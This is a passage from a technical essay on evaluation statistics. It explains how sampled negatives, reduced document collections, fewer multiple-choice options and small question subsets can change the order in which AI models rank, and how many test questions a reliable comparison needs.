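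The larger number of competitors cannot explain all of EXAONE's drop in accuracy. In the Easy condition, it failed on 0.17% of the lists with three correct sentences. Ninety-nine correct sentences make 33 groups of three, so if EXAONE judged each sentence separately, its failure rate could be at most 33 × 0.17%, or 5.6%, but it was 28.6%. The length of the list must have caused most of the failures, and EXAONE's accuracy dropped by about six points for every tenth of the list that came before the faulty sentence.

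Lee and Son tested the effect of length by adding irrelevant text to the prompts. They conclude that telling many similar candidates apart matters more than length. This fits the Gemini models and A.X, whose accuracy hardly changed in the Easy condition. It fits EXAONE and HyperCLOVA less well, because irrelevant English text lowered their accuracy at 100 options by up to 19 and 48 points respectively. Very long multiple-choice questions therefore measure both what a model knows and how well it handles a long list, so a reversal doesn't prove that the shorter test ranked the models' knowledge wrongly.

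Smaller increases have changed the order less. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) merges the options of several questions into one shared list, which gives each question more wrong options without anyone writing new ones. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, five models kept their order at every pool size from three to six. On three image and video benchmarks, one pair of the five models tested changed order. Qwen2.5-VL-7B led Qwen3.5-4B on MMMU-Pro by 37.8% to 33.3% with separate options but trailed it by 23.9% to 26.9% with merged ones, and the two also swapped places on Video-MME. However, options borrowed from other questions are often easy to rule out, so this is a milder test than adding the same number of plausible answers.

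Training can also make a model better at questions with a particular number of options. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) made versions of MMLU-Pro with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options by keeping the right answer and sampling the wrong ones. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models on one version and tested them on others. Performance was best when the training and test questions had the same number of options, and fell as the numbers moved apart. Changing the number of options in a test could therefore reverse the ranking of two models that differ only in how many options they were trained with.

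### Taking the options away

Chandak and colleagues removed the options. In their method, answer matching, the tested model is given only the question and writes a reply, and a second language model checks whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options ("Which of these is true?"), so two annotators selected questions that were specific enough to answer without them and had a single right answer. That left 493 questions from their MMLU-Pro sample and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

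The order of 17 models changed on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and some of the changes were statistically significant. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond, while several proprietary models built for chat rose. The rankings stayed highly stable when a different model was the matcher.

Chandak and colleagues compared individual verdicts from each format with human grades to see which was more accurate. Answer matching agreed with the human graders about as well as they agreed with each other, and multiple choice agreed much less. The difference was clearest on mathematics problems, where software can check a written answer. Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.97 or higher for answer matching and 0.26 for multiple choice. The multiple-choice score was low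 mostly because models picked the right option for problems they couldn't solve without seeing the options.

These results show that the format can change the ranking, but the missing competitors may not be the reason. Models typically worked out an answer first and tried again if it was not among the options. Removing the options takes away this prompt to try again, along with any clues in their wording. The formula (1 − p)^(c − 1) accounts for neither effect, so it can show that a reversal is possible but can't predict its size.

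### Deleting documents at random

Document search is closer to the recommender case. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and scores a document by how close its numbers are to those of the query. Researchers usually report NDCG at 10, which counts only the first ten results. Most of the computation goes into processing the collection, which may contain millions of documents, so evaluators have good reason to shrink it.

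An embedding model scores each document separately, so deleting one leaves the order of the others unchanged. Suppose an evaluator makes a small collection by keeping only the relevant documents and the ten documents that a given model ranks highest for a query. Those ten are still the model's top ten, and its score for that query is exactly the same as on the full collection.

A random sample of a large collection can miss nearly all the pages that search systems rank highly. Fröbe, Parry and colleagues (2025), in *Corpus Subsampling*, give figures for ClueWeb09, a collection of a billion web pages. For a typical set of queries, the systems in an evaluation together placed only about 9,300 different pages in their top results. A random sample of 10,000 pages would contain, on average, 0.09 of them. Some studies nevertheless keep the relevant documents and add random ones, which Fröbe and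 colleagues call "easy negatives".

In *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval* (2022), accuracy on such reduced collections did not necessarily correlate well with accuracy on the full one. *FormBench* (2026), a test of search in patents, kept random shares of the irrelevant passages and found that ten retrievers lost accuracy at very different rates. Between 1% and 75% of these passages, the NDCG at 10 of OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.497 to 0.235, while that of a version of Qwen3 trained on the task fell from 0.746 to 0.512. Different rates of decline need not change the order, though. Five of the retrievers ranked the same at both sizes:

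| Retriever | 1% of irrelevant passages | 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, trained on the task | 0.746 | 0.512 |
| Nomic, trained on the task | 0.718 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3, base version | 0.518 | 0.285 |
| OpenAI-3-large | 0.497 | 0.235 |
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.341 | 0.063 |

BM25, an older keyword-matching method, is an exception to the rule that deleting documents leaves the order of the rest unchanged, because it gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Its scores therefore depend on which other documents are present. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test for AI research agents, enlarged its collection of 100,000 documents tenfold with ordinary web pages. BM25's results improved, probably because the larger collection gave better estimates of how rare each word is, while the results of two neural retrievers got worse. The ranking of the retrievers stayed the same, but so few were tested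 that this is weak evidence that closer competitors would keep their order.

### Keeping the strongest competitors

A test collection can also be shrunk by keeping the documents that search systems confuse with the right ones, instead of deleting documents at random. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) do this in *MMTEB*, the Massive Multilingual Text Embedding Benchmark. They run three systems on the full collection (BM25 and two embedding models), keep the top 250 documents for each query and merge them into one smaller collection. They also limit each dataset to 1,000 queries, so the largest collections shrink from over 5 million documents to at most 250,000.

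They chose 250 after testing seven embedding models, from the older Contriever to NV-Embed-v1, on two datasets. For this test, a single model selected the documents to keep. On Natural Questions, which has one relevant document per query, the order of the seven stayed the same even with one hard negative per query. If the kept documents are merged in the same way, each query's relevant document also competes with the documents kept for all the other queries, which makes the stable order less surprising. On TREC-COVID, which has more than 500 relevant documents per query, the order became unstable at 100 documents per query and kept changing below that, probably because a cut-off of 100 removes many relevant documents as well as irrelevant ones.

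Enevoldsen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between model rankings on the original English benchmark and on a version with all its tasks shortened. That figure covers about a dozen models and includes tasks other than search, so the experiment on two datasets is better evidence of how deleting documents affects rankings. The final English benchmark, which also drops whole tasks, had a correlation of 0.90 with the original.

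When a few systems select the documents, the collection keeps all the wrong documents that those systems rank highly but leaves out some that would have misled a new model. Deleting a wrong document from a model's top ten can raise the model's score but not lower it, so such a collection tends to favour models that did not help to build it.

Fröbe and colleagues tested for this kind of problem with data from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams submit search results and assessors judge the top documents, typically the first ten from each system. Their small collection keeps the first 100 or 1,000 documents from every submitted system. To imitate a new system, they left out one team at a time, along with any documents that only that team had found, and checked how its scores and rank changed.

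They did this for nine TREC tasks on four collections, with all but the weakest quarter of the submitted results, and also ran 20 retrieval systems on the reduced collections. They found that keeping the top 100 to 1,000 documents, which for ClueWeb09 means about 77,000 to 629,000 pages out of a billion, gave reliable estimates for neural models. They warn against selecting documents with BM25 alone, because every document it finds shares words with the query, which favours some kinds of system over others.

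### How closely small collections agree with large ones

*NanoBEIR* is a popular small benchmark that cuts 13 datasets from BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, to 50 queries and at most 10,000 documents each. Tateno (2026) explains in *HAKARI-Bench* that NanoBEIR's irrelevant documents were selected using BM25 and a general-purpose embedding model. Tateno also built small versions of two other benchmarks, with up to 200 queries per task. These keep the relevant documents and any hard negatives marked in the original data, then add other documents in their original order up to a total of about 10,000. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026) repeated the comparison between NanoBEIR and BEIR with other models. It separated encoder-only models, which are built only to represent text, from decoder-only models, which derive from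 text generators.

| Small benchmark | Compared with | Models | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR (Tateno) | BEIR | 19 | 0.973 |
| NanoBEIR (*Self-improving data synthesis*) | BEIR | 9 encoder-only | 0.933 |
| NanoBEIR (*Self-improving data synthesis*) | BEIR | 9 decoder-only | 0.817 |
| NanoMTEB-v2 (Tateno) | MTEB v2 | 18 | 0.983 |
| NanoMMTEB-v2 (Tateno) | MMTEB v2 | 24 | 0.975 |

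The lowest of these correlations, 0.817, still allows some sizeable errors. With nine models, it would result if one model moved four places and two others swapped. In Tateno's comparison with BEIR, no model moved more than three places, but the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.88 to 0.997. MTEB v2 is also a less demanding standard than BEIR because it already uses reduced collections for some tasks. Because all the small benchmarks cut both queries and documents, the correlations can't show which cut caused the disagreements.

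The scores change much more than the order. On one fact-checking task, the models scored from 27.5 to 92.9 on the official version and from 74.1 to 99.1 on Tateno's small version. The narrower range leaves less room to tell good models apart. Tateno recommends small collections for choosing between groups of models and for catching sudden drops in quality, and the full benchmark for close comparisons. When he resampled the tasks for 33 embedding models, pairs about a point apart on the overall average almost never changed order. The models in second to fourth place, about 0.1 points apart, swapped in 31% to 45% of the resamples.

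## Random samples of test questions and the size they need

A random sample of whole test questions gives the right score difference between two models on average, because sampling doesn't change the models' scores on each question. A sample can still put the models in the wrong order, but only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the sample grows.

Recommenders A and C, which changed places when the evaluator sampled negatives, can also be compared on a random sample of users. Suppose that in a large population of users, A puts everyone's hidden item at position 100, while C's positions of 212, 2, 743, 5,342 and 1,548 are equally common. C has the higher mean reciprocal rank because it puts the item second for a fifth of the users. If the evaluator samples users but ranks the whole catalogue for each one, C scores higher in a small sample when at least one of those users is included.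 The chance of this is 49% with 3 users and 96% with 14. If the evaluator instead ranks each hidden item against 99 sampled negatives, adding users makes the wrong order more certain.

If each answer is either right or wrong, the better model is more likely than the worse one to lead in a random sample of any size. Suppose only model A is right on a share a of the questions, and only model B is right on a smaller share b. For every possible sample in which A finishes s questions ahead, there is another in which the two models' results are swapped and B finishes s ahead. Because a is larger than b, the first sample is more likely than the second, by a factor of (a/b)^s.

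### The chance of a correct order

On one question, A's score minus B's is 1 with probability a, −1 with probability b, and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the gap, g = a − b. Its square is 1 whenever exactly one model is right, which happens on a share d = a + b of the questions, so its variance is d − g². Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error (its standard deviation from sample to sample) of √((d − g²)/n). For all but very small samples the normal distribution then gives

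chance of the correct order ≈ Φ(g√n / √(d − g²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and a tie counts as half correct.

Take a gap of 2 points and two models that disagree on 20% of questions. The variance is 0.20 − 0.0004 = 0.1996. With 500 questions the standard error is 2.0 points, the gap is one standard error, and the chance of the correct order is 84%. Solving for n gives

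n = z²(d − g²)/g²,

with z = 1.645 for a 95% chance, or about 1,350 questions. Other gaps, with the same 20% disagreement, give:

| Gap | Correct order, 100 questions | Correct order, 500 questions | Questions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% | 69% | 5,410 |
| 2 points | 67% | 84% | 1,350 |
| 5 points | 87% | 99% | 210 |
| 10 points | 99% | over 99.9% | 50 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

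These numbers apply when both models answer the same questions. If each model gets its own random set, the variances of the two scores add up. Near 50% accuracy, each model's variance is 0.25 per question, which gives a total of 0.5, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 3,400 questions per model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction in variance from shared questions "free" and recommends using them wherever practicable.

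The size of the saving depends on d, which can't be calculated from the models' published averages. At one extreme, A correctly answers every question that B does, plus another 2% of the test, so no sample can put B ahead, and about 150 questions give a 95% chance of including one that separates them. At the other extreme, the models' successes are unrelated, and pairing saves nothing. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the variance of the difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. By this formula, a variance of 0.20 is typical of models that score about 72%.

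A 95% chance of the correct order is a weaker requirement than a statistically significant result. With 1,350 questions, the better model leads 95% of the time, but its lead passes the usual 5% significance test only 38% of the time. Someone who has to choose a model anyway can take the leader, but publishing a claim that one model is better requires more data. For that case, Miller's formula replaces z² with (z₁ + z₂)², where z₁ = 1.96 limits false positives to 5% and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The 2-point example then needs about 3,900 questions. Miller's own example, with a gap of 3 points and a variance of 1/9, needs 969, which is the basis for the suggestion that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

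### The size of the benchmark hardly matters

The formula for n does not include the total number of questions, N, which matters only when the evaluator draws without replacement from a fixed benchmark. In that case, a small correction multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1) and reduces the required sample from n₀ questions to n₀N/(N − 1 + n₀).

Sampled negatives behave very differently. For an item at position 100 in a catalogue of 10,000, it took about 300 negatives to bring the inflation of reciprocal rank to within 5% of the constant factor found far down the list. The last column extends that calculation to other catalogues.

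| Size of benchmark or catalogue | Questions for a 2-point gap | Negatives for position 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 806 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 1,190 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 1,332 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,348 | 30,000 |

The columns measure different things, so only their growth is comparable. The number of negatives needed grows with the catalogue because the 99 items ranked above the right one become a smaller share of it, so a random draw finds them less often. An evaluator interested in the top 1% of the catalogue would not have this problem, but a website with ten slots does not gain more when its catalogue grows.

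The correction for a finite benchmark does not apply to claims about the wider population of similar questions, so running all 500 questions of a benchmark still gives 84%. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the statistical guide by Keller and colleagues, notes that two models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

### Errors that the models share

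A random sample may happen to contain easy questions, which raises every model's score. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, call this the common shift. Let each model's sampling error have variance v, and let the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average error of M models then has variance

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

which never falls below vρ, so testing more models on the same questions doesn't remove the shift. But the difference between two models' errors has variance 2v(1 − ρ), and here a high correlation helps.

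For example, on 500 questions, the score of a model with about 50% accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors of two such models have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their scores has a standard error of only 1.0 point. Both scores may easily be 3 points too high while the order is right. Ling and colleagues attribute the correlation to shared designs and overlapping training data, which lead models to succeed and fail on the same items. A small sample can therefore rank models more reliably than it estimates their scores, so the average error in scores is not enough to judge how well a method for choosing subsets preserves the ranking.

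If every model answers the same questions, the common shift cancels in comparisons, unlike the inflation from sampled negatives. If a leaderboard draws a new random subset for each model it adds, the shifts differ and don't cancel.

### Models that answer differently each time

Random variation in language models' answers adds a second source of noise. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the answers to a given question. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by K but doesn't change the data variance.

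This split explains the p(1 − p) rule. Wang assumes that the probability of success varies across questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. Differences between questions then contribute p(1 − p)/2 to the variance of a single score, and randomness in the answers, or prediction noise, contributes the same amount. If two models have the same chance of success on each question, the differences between questions cancel when their scores are compared. The prediction noise counts once for each model, so the variance of the difference is p(1 − p).

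Real pairs are not quite that similar, but Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise, so averaging repeated answers can help a lot. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has only 164 problems. For models that score near 50% on it, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant, or 8 points with pairing. Pairing and averaging many answers together lower the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

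The spread of scores across reruns of the same test does not measure data noise. If two models each give the same answers every time, one could score 50 out of 100 and the other 52 on every run, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

Miller advises against trying to get stable results with less work by lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. Lowering it changes the quantity the test measures. Suppose model A picks the right answer to every true-or-false question with probability 0.6, while model B does so with probability 0.9 on 80% of the questions and never on the rest. B leads by 72% to 60%. At temperature zero, each model always gives its more likely answer, and A leads by 100% to 80%. Like sampling negatives, lowering the temperature changes the score of each test case, so testing more questions would only confirm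 the new order. Testing at temperature zero is right if people will use the models at that setting.

### Related questions and short tests

The formula for n counts independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. A reading test may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the products of the errors of questions in the same group. Here is what that did to the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

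| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, translated | 1.88 | about 710 |

The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise result. A test author with money for more questions should therefore usually buy new passages rather than more questions about the old ones.

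These ratios are for single scores. When two models are compared, a passage that is equally hard for both cancels out, and only passages that favour one model make the correction necessary. Miller's formula for comparisons therefore applies the correction to the differences between the models' scores. The correction matters for claims about new passages, but it is unnecessary when the evaluator draws individual questions at random from a fixed benchmark and wants only to reproduce the result on that benchmark.

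Several versions of one question form a group too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models with paraphrases and estimates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. If more questions reduced all of that error, an evaluator would need about three to six times as many as one would calculate from the reported errors.

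The normal approximation also becomes unreliable on short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true accuracy they knew. The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on shorter tests. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the usual interval has zero width, as if the model's accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely.

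This affects how much confidence the lead deserves, not which model has the higher score. Many current tests are short, such as MLE-Bench, which Bowyer and colleagues list and which has 75 machine-learning competitions. If two models' results differ on 20% of tasks, 75 tasks give a 95% chance of the correct order only when the gap is about 8 points or more.

### More than two models

Suppose that the scores of 20 models are spaced 2 points apart, and that neighbours disagree on 20% of questions. With 1,350 questions, each pair of neighbours has a 95% chance of being ranked in the right order. Because there are 19 such pairs, the whole list is right only a little over a third of the time. But on average only about one of the 190 possible pairs of models is in the wrong order, so Kendall's τ averages 0.99.

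A list is in the right order if every neighbouring pair is. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of a perfect list can allow each of the 19 neighbouring pairs a 5%/19 chance of being in the wrong order, which takes about 3,900 questions. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) uses pairwise comparisons in a similar way to bound the error of a complete ranking.

The number of models matters less than how close their scores are. Doubling the number of models in the same range of scores halves the gaps between them, which quadruples the number of questions needed to rank them. If two models have exactly the same true score, no sample size helps.

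Someone who only wants the best model can ask for less. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s, when it arose in comparisons of grain varieties and drug treatments. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, describe the earliest solution, by Bechhofer in 1954. The experimenter first chooses an indifference zone δ, the smallest difference worth detecting, and then takes

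n = 2h²σ²/δ²

observations of each alternative, where σ² is the variance of one observation and h depends on the number of alternatives and the required certainty. For two models, σ² = 0.25, δ = 0.02 and 95% certainty, h is 1.645 and n is about 3,400, the same as for separate sets of questions above. For ten models h rises to 2.42 and n to about 7,300. If all ten answer the same questions and every pair disagrees on 20% of them, about 2,900 are enough. Simulation researchers call this device common random numbers.

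The hardest case for Bechhofer's rule is when every other model trails the best by exactly δ. If several models are closer to the best than that, the rule still picks one within δ of the best with the guaranteed probability, which is usually enough for a buyer.

Later procedures save effort by dropping weak candidates early, so that only those that could still win answer the remaining questions. In Paulson's version, all remaining candidates answer one question at a time, and a candidate is dropped once its total trails a rival's by more than a − λn, where a and λ are constants fixed in advance and n is the number of questions so far. The permitted deficit is largest at first, when luck matters most, and shrinks with every question. The method is poorly suited to producing a full leaderboard because the dropped candidates have answered few questions.

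### Scores that are not plain averages

All of this depends on the score being an average over questions. Suppose a test covers ten subjects and the evaluator reports each model's worst subject score. Model A scores 70% in every subject, while B scores 69% in one and 95% in the other nine, so A ranks higher by one point. With ten random questions per subject, A's worst score averages 47%, because at least one of its ten subjects will almost certainly get an unlucky draw. B's averages 68%. The sample reverses the ranking on average, and averaging over repeated samples doesn't correct it, just as with sampled negatives. Asking more questions in each subject does help here, because both models' worst scores approach their true values.

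One milder case is the F1 score, a common measure for classification and search. It combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives the model finds. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual standard error doesn't apply to it directly.

Win rates depend on which models are compared. On some leaderboards, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and a model's score is its average win rate against the other models. Suppose A beats B in 55% of votes and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. A's average is 57.5% and B's is 67.5%, so B ranks higher although A wins their direct contest. If the leaderboard adds a model D that loses to A in 95% of votes and to B in 60%, A's average rises to 70% and B's falls to 65%, so A now ranks higher. The order changes even though the votes between A and B are the same and none of these numbers has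 sampling error. Adding a model to an ordinary benchmark can't change the order of A and B, because their accuracy doesn't depend on which other models are tested.

Elo ratings also reduce each model's contests to one number. Wang notes that such a rating combines the direct contests between two models with their contests against everyone else. Comparing every model with one fixed reference keeps changes in the pool of models from affecting the result, but makes the result depend on the choice of reference. The safest way to find out which of two models people prefer is to count the votes between those two.

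### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to recommend some of these methods. In a NIST guide, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to state whether a score describes the benchmark or the wider population, and they demonstrate a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. With data from 22 language models, the statistical model gave narrower intervals for population accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened a broader companion document for comment until March 31, 2026. That document covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests and report results.

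In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends running several trials per question, reporting uncertainty, and choosing the number of questions by a power analysis, the kind of calculation in Miller's formula. The document leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice, and does not cover red teaming or how to interpret results.

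One of the Network's recommendations makes samples smaller. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance, and the Network tells them to do this on separate questions so that tuning doesn't inflate the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the benchmark for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, though a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. With that split, a benchmark of 500 questions leaves 100 to 150 for the comparison, and in the 2-point example the chance of the correct order falls from 84% to about 70%.

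## Experiments with small subsets of benchmarks

Researchers can check these calculations by taking models that have already answered a whole benchmark and ranking them again on a few of its questions. They can use the same answers to test whether carefully chosen questions preserve the ranking better than random ones.

Yauney and colleagues tested small subsets of benchmark questions with 366 models on MMLU and 470 on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They used the results of up to 300 models to choose the subsets, then compared the remaining models on them. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits of the models and questions.

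### The smallest gap a subset can detect

With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing questions ordered models 2 points apart correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, several methods, including random choice, exceeded 90%. The previous section's figure was 84%, which assumed that the two models disagree on 20% of questions. A figure of 90% implies that they disagree on about 13%, which is plausible for a public leaderboard, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models.

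Yauney and colleagues summarize each subset by the smallest score gap at which it ranks at least 80% of model pairs correctly. With 10 questions, the best selection method could detect a gap of 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro and 6 on BIG-Bench Hard, while random selection needed a gap of 20 points on MMLU. With about 250 questions or more, random selection was competitive with the other methods, and all of them could detect gaps of 2 points or less.

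The measure makes random choice look worse than it is in very small samples, because it counts ties as failures and ten equally weighted questions often produce ties. For models near 50% accuracy, the formula in the previous section, which counts a tie as half correct, gives a detectable gap of about 13 points. Counting ties as failures raises the gap to about 18, close to the reported 20. Methods that weight questions unequally rarely produce ties, so some of their advantage at this sample size may come from how the measure treats ties.

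Developers often need to compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could detect a gap of less than 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by no more than that. They describe these comparisons as "not likely to be preserved", which is a little too strong, since it means that the comparisons fall short of 80% reliability. By the formula, 25 random questions still order two such models 2.5 points apart correctly about 60% of the time, which is better than guessing but a poor basis for choosing a model.

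### Why one correlation looks better

Studies that report a single correlation for a large panel of models usually seem more encouraging. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains that a Kendall's τ of 0.80 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order, because the probability that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order is (τ + 1)/2. But two models chosen at random from a leaderboard usually have scores that are far apart, which makes them easier to order correctly.

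The next table shows how much this matters by applying the formula from the previous section to two imaginary panels of models. One has accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 59%, the range of all the models on MMLU-Pro, and the other has accuracies from 27% to 40%. The variance is the typical value for models with 35% accuracy.

| Random questions | Correct order for a 2-point gap | τ, models from 10% to 59% | τ, models from 27% to 40% |
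|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 58% | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 83% | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The sample is equally good for both panels, and only the mix of easy and hard pairs differs. Adding very weak models to the panel will therefore raise τ without improving the subset.

The same effect appears in the real data. With 10 questions chosen by the Anchor Points method, τ was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, although the detectable gap was 6 points on both. The models' accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA.

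The spread also explains why small subsets often identify the leading models. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the top one was more than 5 points ahead of two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle was that far from only a third. Small subsets therefore help someone find a good model, but not choose between the two best.

*Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that with one twenty-fifth of the questions from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark of about 10,000 questions, no model's rank shifted by more than 5%. This is a loose measure, since a 5% shift on a leaderboard of 400 models would be 20 places.

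### Choosing representative questions

Most selection methods need the full results of some earlier models, called source models. If nearly every source model gets two questions either both right or both wrong, asking both seems wasteful.

Anchor Points builds on this idea. For each pair of questions, the evaluator measures how strongly the source models' confidence in their answers is correlated, then groups the questions that are highly correlated. The subset contains the most central question from each group. In the standard version, each chosen question's weight is the size of its group. If 100 questions form groups of 60, 30 and 10, a new model that correctly answers only the questions chosen from the first and third groups gets an estimated score of 70%.

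tinyBenchmarks groups questions with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing. It describes a model's abilities by a list of numbers θ, and each question by a list α and a number β. The probability of a right answer is

1/(1 + exp(−α·θ + β)),

where α·θ multiplies matching entries and adds the products. With a single ability, β makes the question harder, and α determines how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. If α = β = 1, raising θ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. If α = β = 2, it rises from 50% to 88%.

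The evaluator estimates α and β from the source models' answers, groups questions with similar values, and keeps one question from each group. An extended version, gp-IRT, also estimates the new model's θ from its answers to the chosen questions. It then predicts the model's chance of answering each of the other questions correctly and combines these predictions with the weighted score.

Yauney and colleagues found that Anchor Points was the best method for very small subsets but the worst for subsets of 1,000 questions. The method divides a benchmark into groups and chooses one question from each, and they suspect it did worse because the groups were uneven in size. When it chose 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth contained half of the benchmark. If the score weights each chosen question by the size of its group, 100 questions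 determine half of the score. The score is then no more precise than an average of about 360 equally weighted questions, unless the questions within each group are interchangeable.

The subsets seemed to predict rankings even on questions outside the pool they were chosen from. When the researchers selected from all subjects together, questions from one half of a benchmark predicted the models' ranking on the other half almost as well as on their own half. Selecting within each subject separately worked slightly less well on new questions.

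Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat choosing the questions and predicting the full score from the answers as two separate steps. They choose questions whose results carry a lot of information about the full score but little about each other. They then fit a regression that can also use pairs of questions, because getting both right may indicate more, or less, than the two successes would separately.

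With records from 30 or 50 source models, this combination gave lower errors and higher rank correlations than the other methods on benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers. With fewer source models, gp-IRT gave lower errors but ranked models less well, because its predictions varied too much.

Wang and colleagues search directly for subsets that predict the full scores well. Their method, EssenceBench, removes near-duplicate questions, generates random subsets, and then repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best ones. With 50 questions from MMLU, the prediction error was 2.4 points, compared with 3.5 for random questions. With 500, it was 0.6, compared with 1.2. These errors measure score prediction, which the search also optimizes, not whether the subsets keep the models in the same order.

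### Drawing many random subsets and keeping one

BestRand, the method that Ling and colleagues propose, stays close to random sampling. It uses a few probe models to avoid unlucky draws. To choose 200 questions from a benchmark of 10,000 with the default settings, the evaluator

1. draws a random pool of 800 questions and runs five probe models on it;
2. calculates each probe model's average score on the pool;
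3. draws 128 random subsets of 200 questions from the pool;
4. keeps the subset on which the five probe scores are closest to their pool averages, measured by the sum of squared differences.

All the models under test then answer only those 200 questions. Drawing more candidate subsets takes almost no extra compute because the probe models' answers are already available.

Ling and colleagues tested BestRand on 70 benchmarks. The table shows the average error in a model's estimated score, in percentage points, for subsets containing 2% and 20% of each benchmark.

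| Benchmarks | 2%, random → BestRand | 20%, random → BestRand |
|---|---|---|
| 44 text | 7.37 → 6.27 | 2.11 → 1.73 |
| 16 multimodal | 6.89 → 6.16 | 1.96 → 1.71 |
| 10 agent | 13.32 → 11.94 | 3.65 → 3.14 |

At 20% of the text benchmarks, plain random sampling also had lower errors than tinyBenchmarks (2.26) and Anchor Points (6.41).

BestRand improves accuracy modestly. Error shrinks predictably as a random sample grows, so a random 27% of a text benchmark should be about as accurate as BestRand's 20%. At 20%, BestRand's pool covers 80% of the benchmark, and running five probe models on it takes as many answers as four full evaluations. If a probe answer takes as much compute as any other, the method saves compute only after more than 50 models have been evaluated on the subset. It saves compute sooner when the probe models need less compute or their answers already exist.

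These errors are also weak evidence about order, because BestRand mainly reduces the common shift, which largely cancels when two models are compared on the same questions. Matching the scores of five probe models may still help the order somewhat. For example, if some of them are better at mathematics and others at language, a subset that matches all their scores will probably have a reasonable balance of the two. Ling and colleagues also measured rank correlation, but they focused on score error because rank correlations were generally strong for all the leading methods.

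### When the new models are better than the old ones

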